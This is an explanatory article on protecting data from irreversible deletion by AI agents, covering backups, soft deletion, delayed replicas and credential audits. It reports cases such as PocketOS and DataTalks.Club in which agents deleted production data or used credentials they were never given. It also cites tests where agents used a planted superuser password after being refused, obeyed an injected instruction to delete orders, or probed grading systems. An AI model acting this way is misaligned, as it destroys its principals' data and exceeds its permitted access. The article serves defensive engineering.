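# Protecting data from irreversible deletion by automated agents: backup retention, soft deletion and delayed deletion

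## What happens when data is deleted, and what backups are for

Protecting data against deletion means making sure that an organisation can recover deleted data. The two main tools are the backup, a copy that an application can load after a loss, and the delay, which holds deleted data for days or weeks before destroying it. Engineers developed both to deal with failing disks, typing mistakes and faulty software, but the tools now also have to cover deletions by software agents.

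An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and runs commands itself. Ordinary scripts and scheduled pipelines, which run commands a person wrote beforehand, count as automation. Both need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that allow operations on a system. One credential can be enough to delete a database or a whole cloud account, sometimes along with the backups. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That figure covers damage of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often agents delete things.

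### From the delete command to the last copy

In the simplest set-up, when a program deletes a row, such as a customer's record in a shop's database, the row disappears from later queries but its bytes stay on the disk for a while. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, keeps the old version of the row because other transactions may still need to read it, and a later clean-up called VACUUM frees the space for new rows. The leftover data isn't a reliable way to recover the row, because no ordinary command restores it.

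In soft deletion, the application deliberately keeps the row but marks it as deleted and hides it from normal use. Authorised staff can still restore it. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, lists user support and the recovery of hijacked accounts among the reasons for allowing this. In lazy deletion, the storage provider holds deleted data underneath the application, which can neither see the data nor undo the deletion. The place or state in which deleted data waits, such as a trash folder, is called the staging area. The recovery window is the time between the delete command and the purge, when the data is finally destroyed. After the purge, nobody can restore the data from the staging area.

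Other places may still hold the deleted data. Google Cloud's published timings show that deletion can take months. Suppose the customer table is in a Google Cloud project that someone shuts down on 1 March. Google suspends the project's services and holds its tables for up to 30 days, until 31 March at the latest. Its systems then mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. Google allows about two months from the request for this stage, or until around the end of April.

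The backups last longest. Google's are large snapshots of entire systems, and every snapshot made before the deletion contains the customer's row until that snapshot's retention period ends. A retention period is the length of time an operator keeps a backup or old version. Google commits to finishing the deletion within 180 days of the request, which here means by 28 August. It keeps these backups to recover its own systems after a disaster, so the shop cannot assume that it can get a record back in July just because a copy still exists.

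Destroying an encryption key makes the data encrypted with it unreadable in every copy at once, including backups that are not due to expire for months. This is called cryptographic erasure, and Google Cloud uses it to complete deletions early. Deleting a key by mistake can therefore do as much harm as deleting every copy of the data.

### Four kinds of copy

People use "backup" loosely for any second copy. The differences show up after a mistaken deletion.

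| Copy | What it is | After a mistaken deletion of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | A live second copy that follows every change | Normally loses the same data, often within seconds |
| Snapshot | A read-only image of the data at one moment, often in the same system as the original | Allows a quick restore, provided the snapshot and whatever it depends on survive |
| Backup | A copy kept so that the application can load it again | Allows a restore to the time of the backup, usually more slowly |
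| Archive | A long-term store for audits and legal duties | Preserves information, but the application cannot load it back |

Google distinguishes backups from archives by that last property. A company might move its financial logs to an archive every month and keep them for seven years. Taking a week to retrieve them for an audit would do no harm. But a shop that lost access to its customer records for a week would be harmed, so it needs a backup that it can restore sooner.

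The word "snapshot" covers two designs. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a snapshot as a record of only those portions of the data that have changed relative to a base. Such snapshots are often useless if the base is gone. However, the draft's glossary calls snapshots full copies. Anyone relying on snapshots needs to know which design the product uses, because a team that takes them hourly can still lose everything along with the original volume.

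Exporting a database to a file on the same filesystem helps against a bad command inside the database, but not against a fault or a delete command in the filesystem. Google's rule is that protecting against a failure at one layer requires copies on different components at that layer. Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup until a set date.

### Why replication does not protect against deletion

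Replication lets a service survive a broken disk or a flooded data centre by copying every change, including deletions, to a second place. Google considers "we have replication" a classic but flawed answer when a team is asked whether it has a backup, because automatic synchronisation spreads a mistaken deletion to all the copies, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

*Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a typical lag of under a second for copying an Aurora database to another region. It warns that continuous replication may not protect against the destruction of data unless the customer also keeps old versions or can restore to an earlier moment. Fast replication helps a customer survive an outage, but it also usually carries a mistaken deletion to the second copy within a second. According to MySQL's *Replication of DROP ... IF EXISTS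 Statements*, MySQL passes on a command such as DROP DATABASE IF EXISTS even when the source has no such database, to ensure that none remains on the replica.

A delayed replica can protect against a mistaken delete because it applies each change a set time after its source does. MySQL recommends this delay for protecting against user mistakes, among other uses. AWS's *Amazon Aurora MySQL now supports multi-source replication and delayed replication* (2026) describes the same feature as a safeguard against human error. Staff stop the replica before the harmful change reaches it, then promote it to be the live database. With a one-hour delay, they have an hour to notice the mistake and stop the replica. In MySQL, a reset command sets the delay back to zero, so the protection also depends on controlling who can administer the replica.

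The other exception is Amazon's S3, which stores files as objects in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*, an ordinary deletion by default adds a marker only in the source bucket, so the copy in the destination bucket stays available. If an administrator turns on replication of these markers, the object disappears from normal view in both buckets. Someone assessing an existing system therefore has to check this setting to know whether the second copy would stay available after a deletion.

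### What a restore loses, and how long it takes

A shop backs up its database every night at 02:00. At 23:00 on Tuesday, a delete command empties the customer table. The newest backup is 21 hours old, so a restore loses every customer added and every address corrected since 02:00. The recovery point, the amount of recent data that a restore loses, is 21 hours. If staff need until 04:00 to find, load and check the backup, the recovery time is five hours.

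Planners set a target for each, the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. *Recovery Point Objective*, from the storage industry association SNIA, defines the first as the longest acceptable period of lost changes, which can be zero. NIST's *RPO* defines it as the moment to which data must be restored. Under either definition, the interval between copies limits how recent the restored data can be. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, a business that can tolerate losing five minutes of data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes.

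The copies made most often tend to be the closest to the original, so the most recent copy is also the most likely to be lost with it. In Google's example, a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, exporting the database to the filesystem takes 40 minutes, and fully backing up that filesystem takes hours. Loading the data back probably takes as long as copying it out did.

The damage is worse if nobody looks at the customer table until Wednesday morning. By then the 02:00 job has run again and backed up an empty table. A shop that keeps only its latest backup lost its last good copy when that job ran, three hours after the deletion. A shop that keeps older backups can return to Tuesday at 02:00, but it must then merge the old customer records with whatever arrived on Wednesday, which Google says significantly complicates a restore.

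### Google's three layers and 24 kinds of loss

No single copy or delay covers all these cases, so Google arranges its defences in layers, each meant for rarer losses than the one before. Soft deletion comes first because software bugs cause the vast majority of data loss and corruption in fast-changing applications. A trash folder protects users from their own mistakes, soft deletion protects them mainly from developers' mistakes, and lazy deletion gives similar protection when a provider's customers are themselves developers. The second layer is backups and the procedures for restoring from them.

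The third layer is early detection. Google runs programs that regularly check stored data for inconsistencies. One of them compares the files listed in Google Drive folders with the contents actually in storage. These checks are useful even if they don't restore anything, because recovery windows and backups help only if someone discovers the loss before they expire.

To test whether a set of defences is complete, Google classifies losses by three factors:

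- **Root cause:** user action, operator error, application bugs, defects in infrastructure, faulty hardware or a site catastrophe.
- **Scope:** widespread, or confined to a small subset of users.
- **Rate:** all at once, or creeping.

Google classifies data loss by six causes, two scopes and two rates, and asks that a restore plan account for all 24 combinations. This is useful because different combinations defeat different layers of protection. A fire in a data centre destroys soft-deleted rows along with the live ones, so only a copy elsewhere helps. A bug that deletes ten rows a minute removes 14,400 a day, few enough to escape notice in a large table. If it runs for six weeks before anyone investigates, and soft-deleted rows are purged after 30 days, the earliest rows it deleted are already gone.

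Across 19 data recoveries at Google, the most common user-visible losses came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest were slow, low-grade losses discovered weeks or months after the bug was released.

This list has no separate entry for agents, and it hardly needs one. If an agent runs a wrong delete command with an engineer's credential, the result is indistinguishable from operator error at the database level. If an agent writes a faulty clean-up job, the fault is an application bug, possibly of the creeping kind.

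### What changes when an agent deletes

Agents mostly change how a mistaken deletion comes about and how long anyone has to interrupt it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that an agent wiped the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another case, at some 466 files a second. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in. Agents also have looser access. Automation normally runs with credentials that somebody assigned to it, but an agent can read configuration files while it works and use a key that an engineer left in one. A colleague can review a script before its first run, but an agent composes its commands as it goes, so nobody sees them beforehand unless the system pauses for approval. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes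 TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent in roughly that position, with access to a production server and no supervision.

Google found a similar problem among people long before, when its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion-related code without knowing the existing code well. An agent that starts a task with little knowledge of a system's history is in much the same position. Google's remedy of building soft deletion into the interface, so that a newcomer's code cannot easily bypass it, also applies to agents.

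An easier remedy is to tell the agent not to delete anything important. This is worth doing and probably prevents many accidents, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction and correctly understands what its commands will affect. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in the 48,000-file case, the user had explicitly told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy. The folders contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended and the real project began, an error that a more emphatic instruction would not have corrected.

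A system that can reverse deletions does not depend on the agent being right. Cross also reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude got the files back because Dropbox, a file-storage service, kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. Google's security engineers used similar reasoning when they built App Engine, a service that runs other people's code. They assumed that some of their defences would fail and designed each layer around the likely failures of the one before.

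A deletion stays reversible only if the agent cannot make it permanent. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* describes a feature that meets this condition for files in its storage service. The feature is on by default with a seven-day window, during which nobody can permanently delete the object. A trash folder that the same credential can empty offers much less protection. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that the machines that use the data should not be able to change the settings that protect it. They are writing about ordinary computers, but the requirement applies equally well to agents.

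## Finding out which data and copies an agent could delete

An organisation can recover from a mistaken deletion only if some copy of the data survives, so the first step is to find out which copies an agent could destroy. The auditor lists every credential the agent can read and every copy of the data, then marks which credentials can destroy which copies. If a single credential can destroy every copy, a few wrong commands can permanently destroy the data.

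A spreadsheet is enough for this. The hard part is completing the lists, because the dangerous entries are often ones people overlook, such as a token in an old file or a snapshot that is deleted with its disk.

### Listing the credentials and the copies

The list of credentials should include every credential the agent can read, which is usually far more than it was given for the task. An agent on a developer's laptop normally runs with the developer's own permissions, so it can open other projects' configuration files, keys that command-line tools save after a login, and old scripts containing passwords. Searching only the current project's folder misses all of these. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines failures reported by users of coding agents. In one, an agent trying to fix a connection error read a local file and sent production secrets to an outside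 service's logs. In another, an agent with access to a single directory used a file path to get outside it and changed source files in a different repository.

Databases can contain credentials too. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested agents on nine database systems and planted the password of a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, in an ordinary application table. Agents with restricted accounts used that password in 24 of 4,032 trials. The overall rate is low mainly because most agents never saw the password. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20. Agents mostly used the password after the database rejected an operation, often a change to a table's structure that their own account could not make.

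Next to each credential, the auditor lists what it permits, relying on the provider's permission settings rather than the purpose it was created for, which is a poor guide. Where the settings are unclear, staff can test the credential on a throwaway system. If a credential can create accounts or issue new keys, the auditor should also list anything those accounts or keys could do.

The list of copies should include the live database, replicas, snapshots, exported files, backups held with other companies, and any copies that the hosting provider keeps for its own use. Each entry should give the copy's age and location. Location matters because, in many systems, deleting a container such as a virtual disk or a cloud project also deletes everything inside it. An agent whose credential doesn't permit it to delete a snapshot may still be able to destroy the snapshot by deleting the disk that holds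 it. The auditor therefore has to check whether any operation the credential allows would delete the copy, even indirectly, and should assume that one would until somebody has checked.

The test has to combine what all the credentials an agent can read would let it delete. If one token can delete the database and its snapshots, and another can delete only the backups, an agent that can read both can delete every copy, even though neither token alone can.

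### PocketOS: a token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, deleted the company's production database. (Some reports give 27 April, the day the founder, Jer Crane, announced that the data was back.) Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

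The agent needed a token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, and Railway's system deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

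When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to the command, but this one is consistent with the request, which identified the volume by a long ID and did not mention an environment.

Crane wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab disagrees in part in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment within a project. They could also use OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside application specific permissions. PocketOS's token covered the whole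 account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make these choices obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

A narrower token might have helped less than this suggests. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what they can do there. A project token for changing production domains could probably still have deleted the production volume. A token confined to staging would have been safer, but it could not have managed production domains.

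Here is the audit for PocketOS. The staging-only token is hypothetical, and its column assumes that Railway enforces the limit.

| Copy | Where it was | Could the token the agent found destroy it? | Could a staging-only token destroy it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production volume | Railway | Yes | No | The agent deleted it in one call |
| Snapshots of that volume | In the same volume, according to Crane | Yes, by deleting the volume | No | They disappeared from PocketOS's view |
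| Three-month-old backup | Offsite, according to Cyera | No, as far as the accounts show | No | PocketOS restored it first |
| Railway's disaster backups | Offsite, under Railway's control | No | No | Railway recovered the data |

PocketOS would have passed the simplest version of the test, because the token couldn't reach one of its backups. But that backup was three months old, and restoring it lost every reservation and new customer since January. A more useful test is therefore whether one credential can destroy every copy recent enough to keep the business running. PocketOS would have failed this version, leaving aside Railway's internal copies.

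Crane and Railway gave different accounts of the backups. On the Saturday, Crane wrote that they had been deleted along with the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." A few days later, Abdelwahab wrote that the API call had triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of disasters, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and that PocketOS had all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery in a message included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Kaya and colleagues attribute the recovery to Railway's own backups.

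The two accounts are compatible, because Crane was describing what PocketOS could restore on Saturday and Railway was describing what it later managed to restore. It remains unclear whether the snapshots survived or only Railway's offsite copies did. An audit should rate backups by what the customer can restore at the time, as Crane did, because a copy that the customer can neither see nor load doesn't help during an outage. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then rental customers had been arriving to find that staff had no record of them, and Crane had spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

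The provider's internal copies still belong on the list, but in a separate group, because customers usually cannot count on having data restored from them, as with Google's system snapshots. After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to deletions made through its API.

### DataTalks.Club: a clean-up with the wrong list

PocketOS had never meant the agent to have the token, but Alexey Grigorev, owner of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, deliberately gave his agent access. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, and its destroy command removes everything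 recorded there.

Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete only those.

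While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole production platform. Grigorev missed this, and the agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This sounded logical to him because Terraform had created them, so he let the agent go ahead. At about 11 p.m., the command removed the course platform's database and the network and servers around it.

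The deletion also removed the automated snapshots. AWS's event log still listed a backup that had run at two that morning, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. A log entry for a successful backup is therefore weak evidence that the backup still exists. AWS support confirmed that the deletion request had included the snapshots, but then found one on its own side that Grigorev could not see. He had already upgraded his support plan to get a faster reply, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS made the snapshot available to him. It held two and a half years of coursework, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

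The table for this case needs separate columns for what the credential allowed the agent to delete and what the command it ran could delete, because the two differed. The table also includes a backup that Grigorev added afterwards.

| Copy | `terraform destroy` with the old state file | The agent's AWS access, used directly |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Destroyed | Yes |
| Automated nightly snapshots | Destroyed with the database | Yes |
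| Snapshot that AWS held internally | Out of reach | No |
| New backups in S3, outside Terraform | Out of reach | Probably, unless its permissions exclude them |

The agent had the same access all evening, but the arrival of an old state file changed which resources Terraform would remove. Until then, someone who judged the risk by the task, deleting a few duplicates, would have been right to expect little harm. The marks should reflect the most destructive action a credential allows, because a mistake in the instructions or in a file can cause that action even during a small job.

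Grigorev later switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, made backups that Terraform does not manage, kept old versions of files in S3, and set up a daily restore test. A second `terraform destroy` would probably stop at the deletion protection, and in any case would not touch the new backups. These measures give less protection if an agent uses the AWS credential directly. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still switch off deletion protection from the command line, and if the same AWS access covers the S3 backups, the agent could destroy every copy he controls. He has also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, which removes the immediate danger for as long as he keeps to it. Separate AWS accounts for development and production, which he was considering for the new site, would change which data and copies each credential could delete.

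### Permissions and commands that are easy to misjudge

An agent may still be able to destroy data when its account cannot drop tables, so marking that data "no" could be a mistake. Kaya and colleagues compared agents that had the database's default access, usually a superuser's, with agents on restricted accounts based mostly on each vendor's own advice. On PostgreSQL, the agents permanently lost original records in 21 of 432 trials with default access and 21 of 432 with restricted accounts. On MySQL, the figures were 31 with default access and 29 with restricted accounts.

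The restricted accounts made so little difference because they could still delete rows, as most applications need to. In one task, the agent was prompted to free disk space at once. When the database blocked it from dropping or emptying a table, the agent deleted rows from that table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In another task, the agent followed an instruction hidden in a customer-support note and deleted the cancelled orders. Restricting the account helped where it removed the operation causing the losses. On Valkey, a key-value database, losses of original records fell from 48 trials to none, because nearly all of them came from commands that empty a whole database. An auditor should therefore mark a copy as destructible if the credential can delete or overwrite its rows, even if it cannot remove the table.

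The same experiment gives good reason to distrust a backup stored beside the original. The researchers had placed a full copy of the orders table in the same database. Agents with full access caused permanent losses in 392 trials, and in 215 of these they destroyed only the backup. In 154 of those 215 trials, the prompt had told the agent to remove everything outside a list of tables, and the list left out the backup. In the other 61, the agent was trying to free disk space, and an unused copy of a large table was the easiest thing to remove. Agents that find a local backup during a clean-up may well delete it first, for reasons many people would find sensible.

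Command names can be as misleading as permissions about what an agent could delete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database, hosted at Supabase. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma uses a "shadow" database that it empties and rebuilds each time, and the agent had supplied the production database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer had to refill the rest from other sources. A filter that looks for words like DROP or DELETE would probably have let the command through, because nothing in the word "diff" suggests deletion.

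Folder links cause the same problem, as in the case of the 48,000 deleted files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the test copy contained 614 such links, and that the agent deleted about 55,550 files when only about 7,300 were meant to go. The deleted files included the stored file contents and history of the local Git repository. Git keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and many developers treat it as their backup. Here it could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents needed to restore them. A local repository therefore belongs in the same row of the audit as the working files, and only a copy pushed to another machine belongs in a separate row.

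### How often agents delete data

The most carefully checked count of safety failures by AI coding tools comes from Al Hasan and Biswas. They collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used the votes of three language models to narrow these to 789 reports of safety failures, of which human reviewers confirmed 547. Of the confirmed reports, 134 involved destructive operations, in which an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. Data was lost in 170 of the 547 cases (31%). One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, along with 23 days of work.

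More than 65% of the failures in their data arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which gives some idea of when to worry. In both cases something is already broken, and deleting and recreating it often looks like a quick solution. The PocketOS agent was in this position when it encountered the mismatched credential. None of the 185 research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed covered destructive operations, even though these were among the most common failures in the reports.

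Other collections are broader. Cyera narrowed 7,246 public records to 344 verified cases and classified 65 of them as deletions of data or code, mostly by coding agents. Its totals need some caution because its three main categories add up to 218 cases, but it reports 188 cases without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events. Of these, 92 were failures with no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. The registry also covers robots and self-driving vehicles, and generative systems that acted themselves account for only 38 of the 92 failures and 34 of the 87 that did harm. Kumar and colleagues don't count deletions separately. They work for Anaconda and disclose that it sells security products for agents, and Cyera sells such products too.

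The year's individual cases range from trivial to severe. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that deleted a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss during a test of protections against deletion. The cases of the television edit mentioned earlier and the law professor's lecture notes also date from 2026. In many of these cases, the agent deleted data as a side effect of another task, such as making a backup or changing page numbers.

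Laboratory tests record every attempt, so they can produce rates. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials with six small open models, on tasks that contained hidden hazards. With full access, the share of trials in which protected rows were permanently lost ranged from zero on Cassandra (432 trials) to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before a table is dropped or emptied. Rates varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%. These figures include losses of the backup copy. If only original records are counted, the highest rate is 11%, on Valkey.

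Kaya and colleagues also summarise SABER, a test that judges coding agents by the state in which they leave their workspace. Every model tested took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, with little difference between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. The 54% figure covers harmful actions of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often agents delete data. The similar results across model sizes, and the PocketOS case, which involved Anthropic's flagship model at the time, make it seem less likely that a larger model will solve the problem.

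*InfraBench* (2026) comes closer to an administrator's ordinary work because its agents repair and run infrastructure. Its reviewers flagged 27 risky actions in the action logs of 515 trials. Most were attempts to look into the grading system, and three were destructive operations on files. In one, an agent deleted the live data of a Cassandra replica it was supposed to repair. In another, an agent wiped a server to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. An experienced operator might also wipe the server, but only after checking that other servers held the same data. Three cases in 515 trials is about 0.6%, but the true number may be higher because the published findings are not a review of every action.

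None of these percentages carries over directly to everyday use. Kaya and colleagues built their tasks around traps, such as an urgent demand for disk space or a backup stored in the way, and most working sessions contain no such traps. The models they tested were also far weaker than those companies now use. The results are better evidence of which permissions matter and which copies an agent tends to remove.

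### What incident lists leave out

Incident lists record deletions that became public, but not how many times agents worked without deleting anything, so they can't show how often agents delete data. Kumar and colleagues point out this limitation in their own list. Cyera's 65 deletions would mean one in about 15,000 sessions if they came from a million sessions, or one in about 15 million if they came from a billion, and the list doesn't indicate which is closer.

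Trends have the same weakness. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a steep rise from that December, which it links to the spread of coding agents in companies. Incidents could increase tenfold because agents run ten times as many sessions, with no change in how often an agent goes wrong. More press interest would also raise the count.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Cyera believes that companies hide many losses, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report a protection that worked. Sources sometimes disagree about whether an agent caused an incident, so the count also depends on whose account is accepted. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the Financial Times linked an AWS outage to changes made by Amazon's coding tool Kiro, while Amazon called it user error.

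For readers interested in recovery, the most serious gap in the lists is that they often record a deletion but not whether the data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text, reports that the agent deleted all the backups but does not mention the recovery. Cyera, writing a month after Railway had restored the data, still described some of it as permanently lost. Kumar and colleagues found too little information in their sources to analyse whether the harm in each case was reversible. A reader who relied on such entries would overestimate how much data agents have permanently destroyed and learn little about which copies were used to restore the rest.

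Logs of ordinary sessions could help estimate how often, per session, agents destroy important data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, all from developers who had chosen to make their logs public. If agents destroyed important data once in 100,000 sessions, even a random sample of that size would contain no example about four times out of five. Yet a company whose staff ran 200 sessions a day, or 73,000 a year, would have a roughly even chance of at least one such deletion in a year. A team that has gone a few months without one therefore has only weak evidence that its agents are safe, and still needs to check which copies the agents' credentials can reach.

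## Keeping backups beyond the reach of ordinary credentials

When an audit finds a credential that can delete both the live data and every recent backup, the remedy is to change the backup permissions so that whoever can delete the data cannot also delete its backups.

A company that trusts its staff completely can still need this separation, because a storage system checks only whether a credential permits an operation. An engineer clearing out a test system, an agent that has mistaken the live system for the test system, and a thief with a copied key all send the same valid request. Backups that the credential cannot delete survive both the agent's mistake and the theft. Stronger logins would only make theft harder, since the agent logged in legitimately, and clearer instructions might prevent the agent's mistake but wouldn't stop a thief.

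### Code Spaces

In June 2014 a break-in put Code Spaces, a company that hosted customers' source code, out of business. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduced the company's notice to its customers. The attack began on 17 June with a flood of traffic against the company's servers, a kind of attack it was used to handling. But an intruder had also got into the control panel for its Amazon servers, left messages there, and then tried to extort money.

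Code Spaces changed its passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting things after noticing that the company was trying to regain control. By the time the company regained access to its control panel, it had lost its S3 buckets, every disk snapshot and machine image, and some of its disks and servers. It said most of its data, backups and offsite backups were partly or completely gone. Goldman (2014) reported in *Code Spaces Destroyed by Cyber Attack* that the company shut down permanently.

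According to Code Spaces, the intruder never got inside the servers, because that required private keys, but could do the damage from the control panel alone. The offsite backups were no safer than the others, presumably because the same panel could delete them. An agent with an administrator's login has the same power, and the PocketOS agent needed only a valid token.

*Offline backups in an online world* (2019) is a post by James L of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. It reports that the NCSC had seen "numerous incidents" of ransomware, malicious software that makes data unreadable until the victim pays, encrypting connected USB and network drives that held backups. In other incidents, attackers had compromised connected cloud storage. The post gives no count, so it shows that attackers reach backups but not in what share of attacks.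 Surveys that give a percentage often come from companies that sell backup products, so readers should check who paid for a survey before relying on it.

### A disk that kept what it was told to delete

Strunk, Goodson and colleagues had described a defence against this kind of loss 14 years earlier, in *Self-Securing Storage* (2000). Their storage device was designed to protect data even if an intruder took over the computer attached to it. The device recorded every request and kept old versions of the data for a set time, whatever commands the computer sent. An intruder could delete a file from view, but the old version stayed on the device until that time ran out.

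Strunk and colleagues found that the device performed comparably to conventional storage. They calculated that disks of the time could reasonably hold every version written over several weeks, especially if the device compressed the data and stored only the differences between versions. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (2002), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues also used the device's position to detect suspicious activity. The device sat behind a narrow interface that accepted only storage requests, so an intruder who controlled the computer did not automatically control the device.

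Cloud storage locks apply the same idea at the provider's API instead of the disk interface. However, they protect only the copies that a customer has placed under a lock, whereas the 2000 design kept every version automatically.

### Ranking the arrangements

NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published in November 2024, sets out five principles that are useful for judging a backup system. Backups should survive attempts to destroy them, and an attacker should not be able to block the customer's access to them. The customer should be able to restore an older version if newer ones are corrupt. The encryption keys should also be protected, and significant changes should trigger alerts.

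The table lists the arrangements roughly from weakest to strongest, and they differ mainly on the first principle. Staff should run the tests on a throwaway copy, since a successful deletion destroys the copy.

| Arrangement | Who can still destroy the copy | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate role in the same account | Anyone who can change roles or delete the account | With the production credential, try to delete a backup, then try to grant that credential the backup role |
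| Separate account | Administrators of the backup account, or of the organisation that owns both accounts | Search the machines that agents use for logins to the backup account |
| Backup system that fetches the data | Administrators of the backup system | Search production for any credential that the backup storage accepts |
| Write-only access | Whoever sets the permissions and retention rules | Upload a file under an existing name and check that the old one survives |
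| Lock that a privileged role can lift | Anyone with that role | List everyone who has the role, including through groups |
| Deletion that several people must approve | The requester and approvers together, or one person with both roles | Request a deletion, withhold approval and check that it fails |
| Lock that nobody can lift | Whoever can close the account or destroy the encryption key | Try a permanent deletion with the most powerful login |
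| Offline copy | Anyone who can physically reach it, or any program that can reach it while it is connected | Try to reach it from production, then load it on a separate machine |

Combining arrangements often works better than switching to the one in the next row. Locking backups in a separate account, for instance, also protects them from someone who can close the production account.

### Separate roles and separate accounts

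The easiest step is to use a separate role for managing backups. Google Cloud advises that the user who triggers a backup should not be able to delete backups or change how long the system keeps them. An agent that runs the nightly backup job then cannot delete the backups it creates. However, an account administrator can usually assign roles, so an agent running with an administrator's login could give itself the backup role in one command. The tests by Kaya and colleagues showed that a refusal does not necessarily end an agent's attempt.

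Backups can be kept in a separate account from production. Google recommends a restricted project that holds only the backup vaults, the containers in which its service stores backups, with production and development in their own projects. A break-in at a production project then doesn't by itself give access to the vaults. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a similar feature in preview for virtual machines. It lets a vault protect machines in other subscriptions, the units into which Azure customers divide their resources.

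This separation can disappear if an engineer logs in to both accounts on a laptop where an agent runs. Whoever manages the backup account should use a different identity for it, preferably on a machine where no agent runs. They should also find out who administers the organisation that both accounts belong to, because that person may be able to control both.

### Fetching the data, or only adding to it

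A production server often sends its own backups to storage, so it needs a credential for that storage. A backup system can instead log in to production and fetch the data. The server then needs no credential for the backups, so an agent searching its files will not find one.

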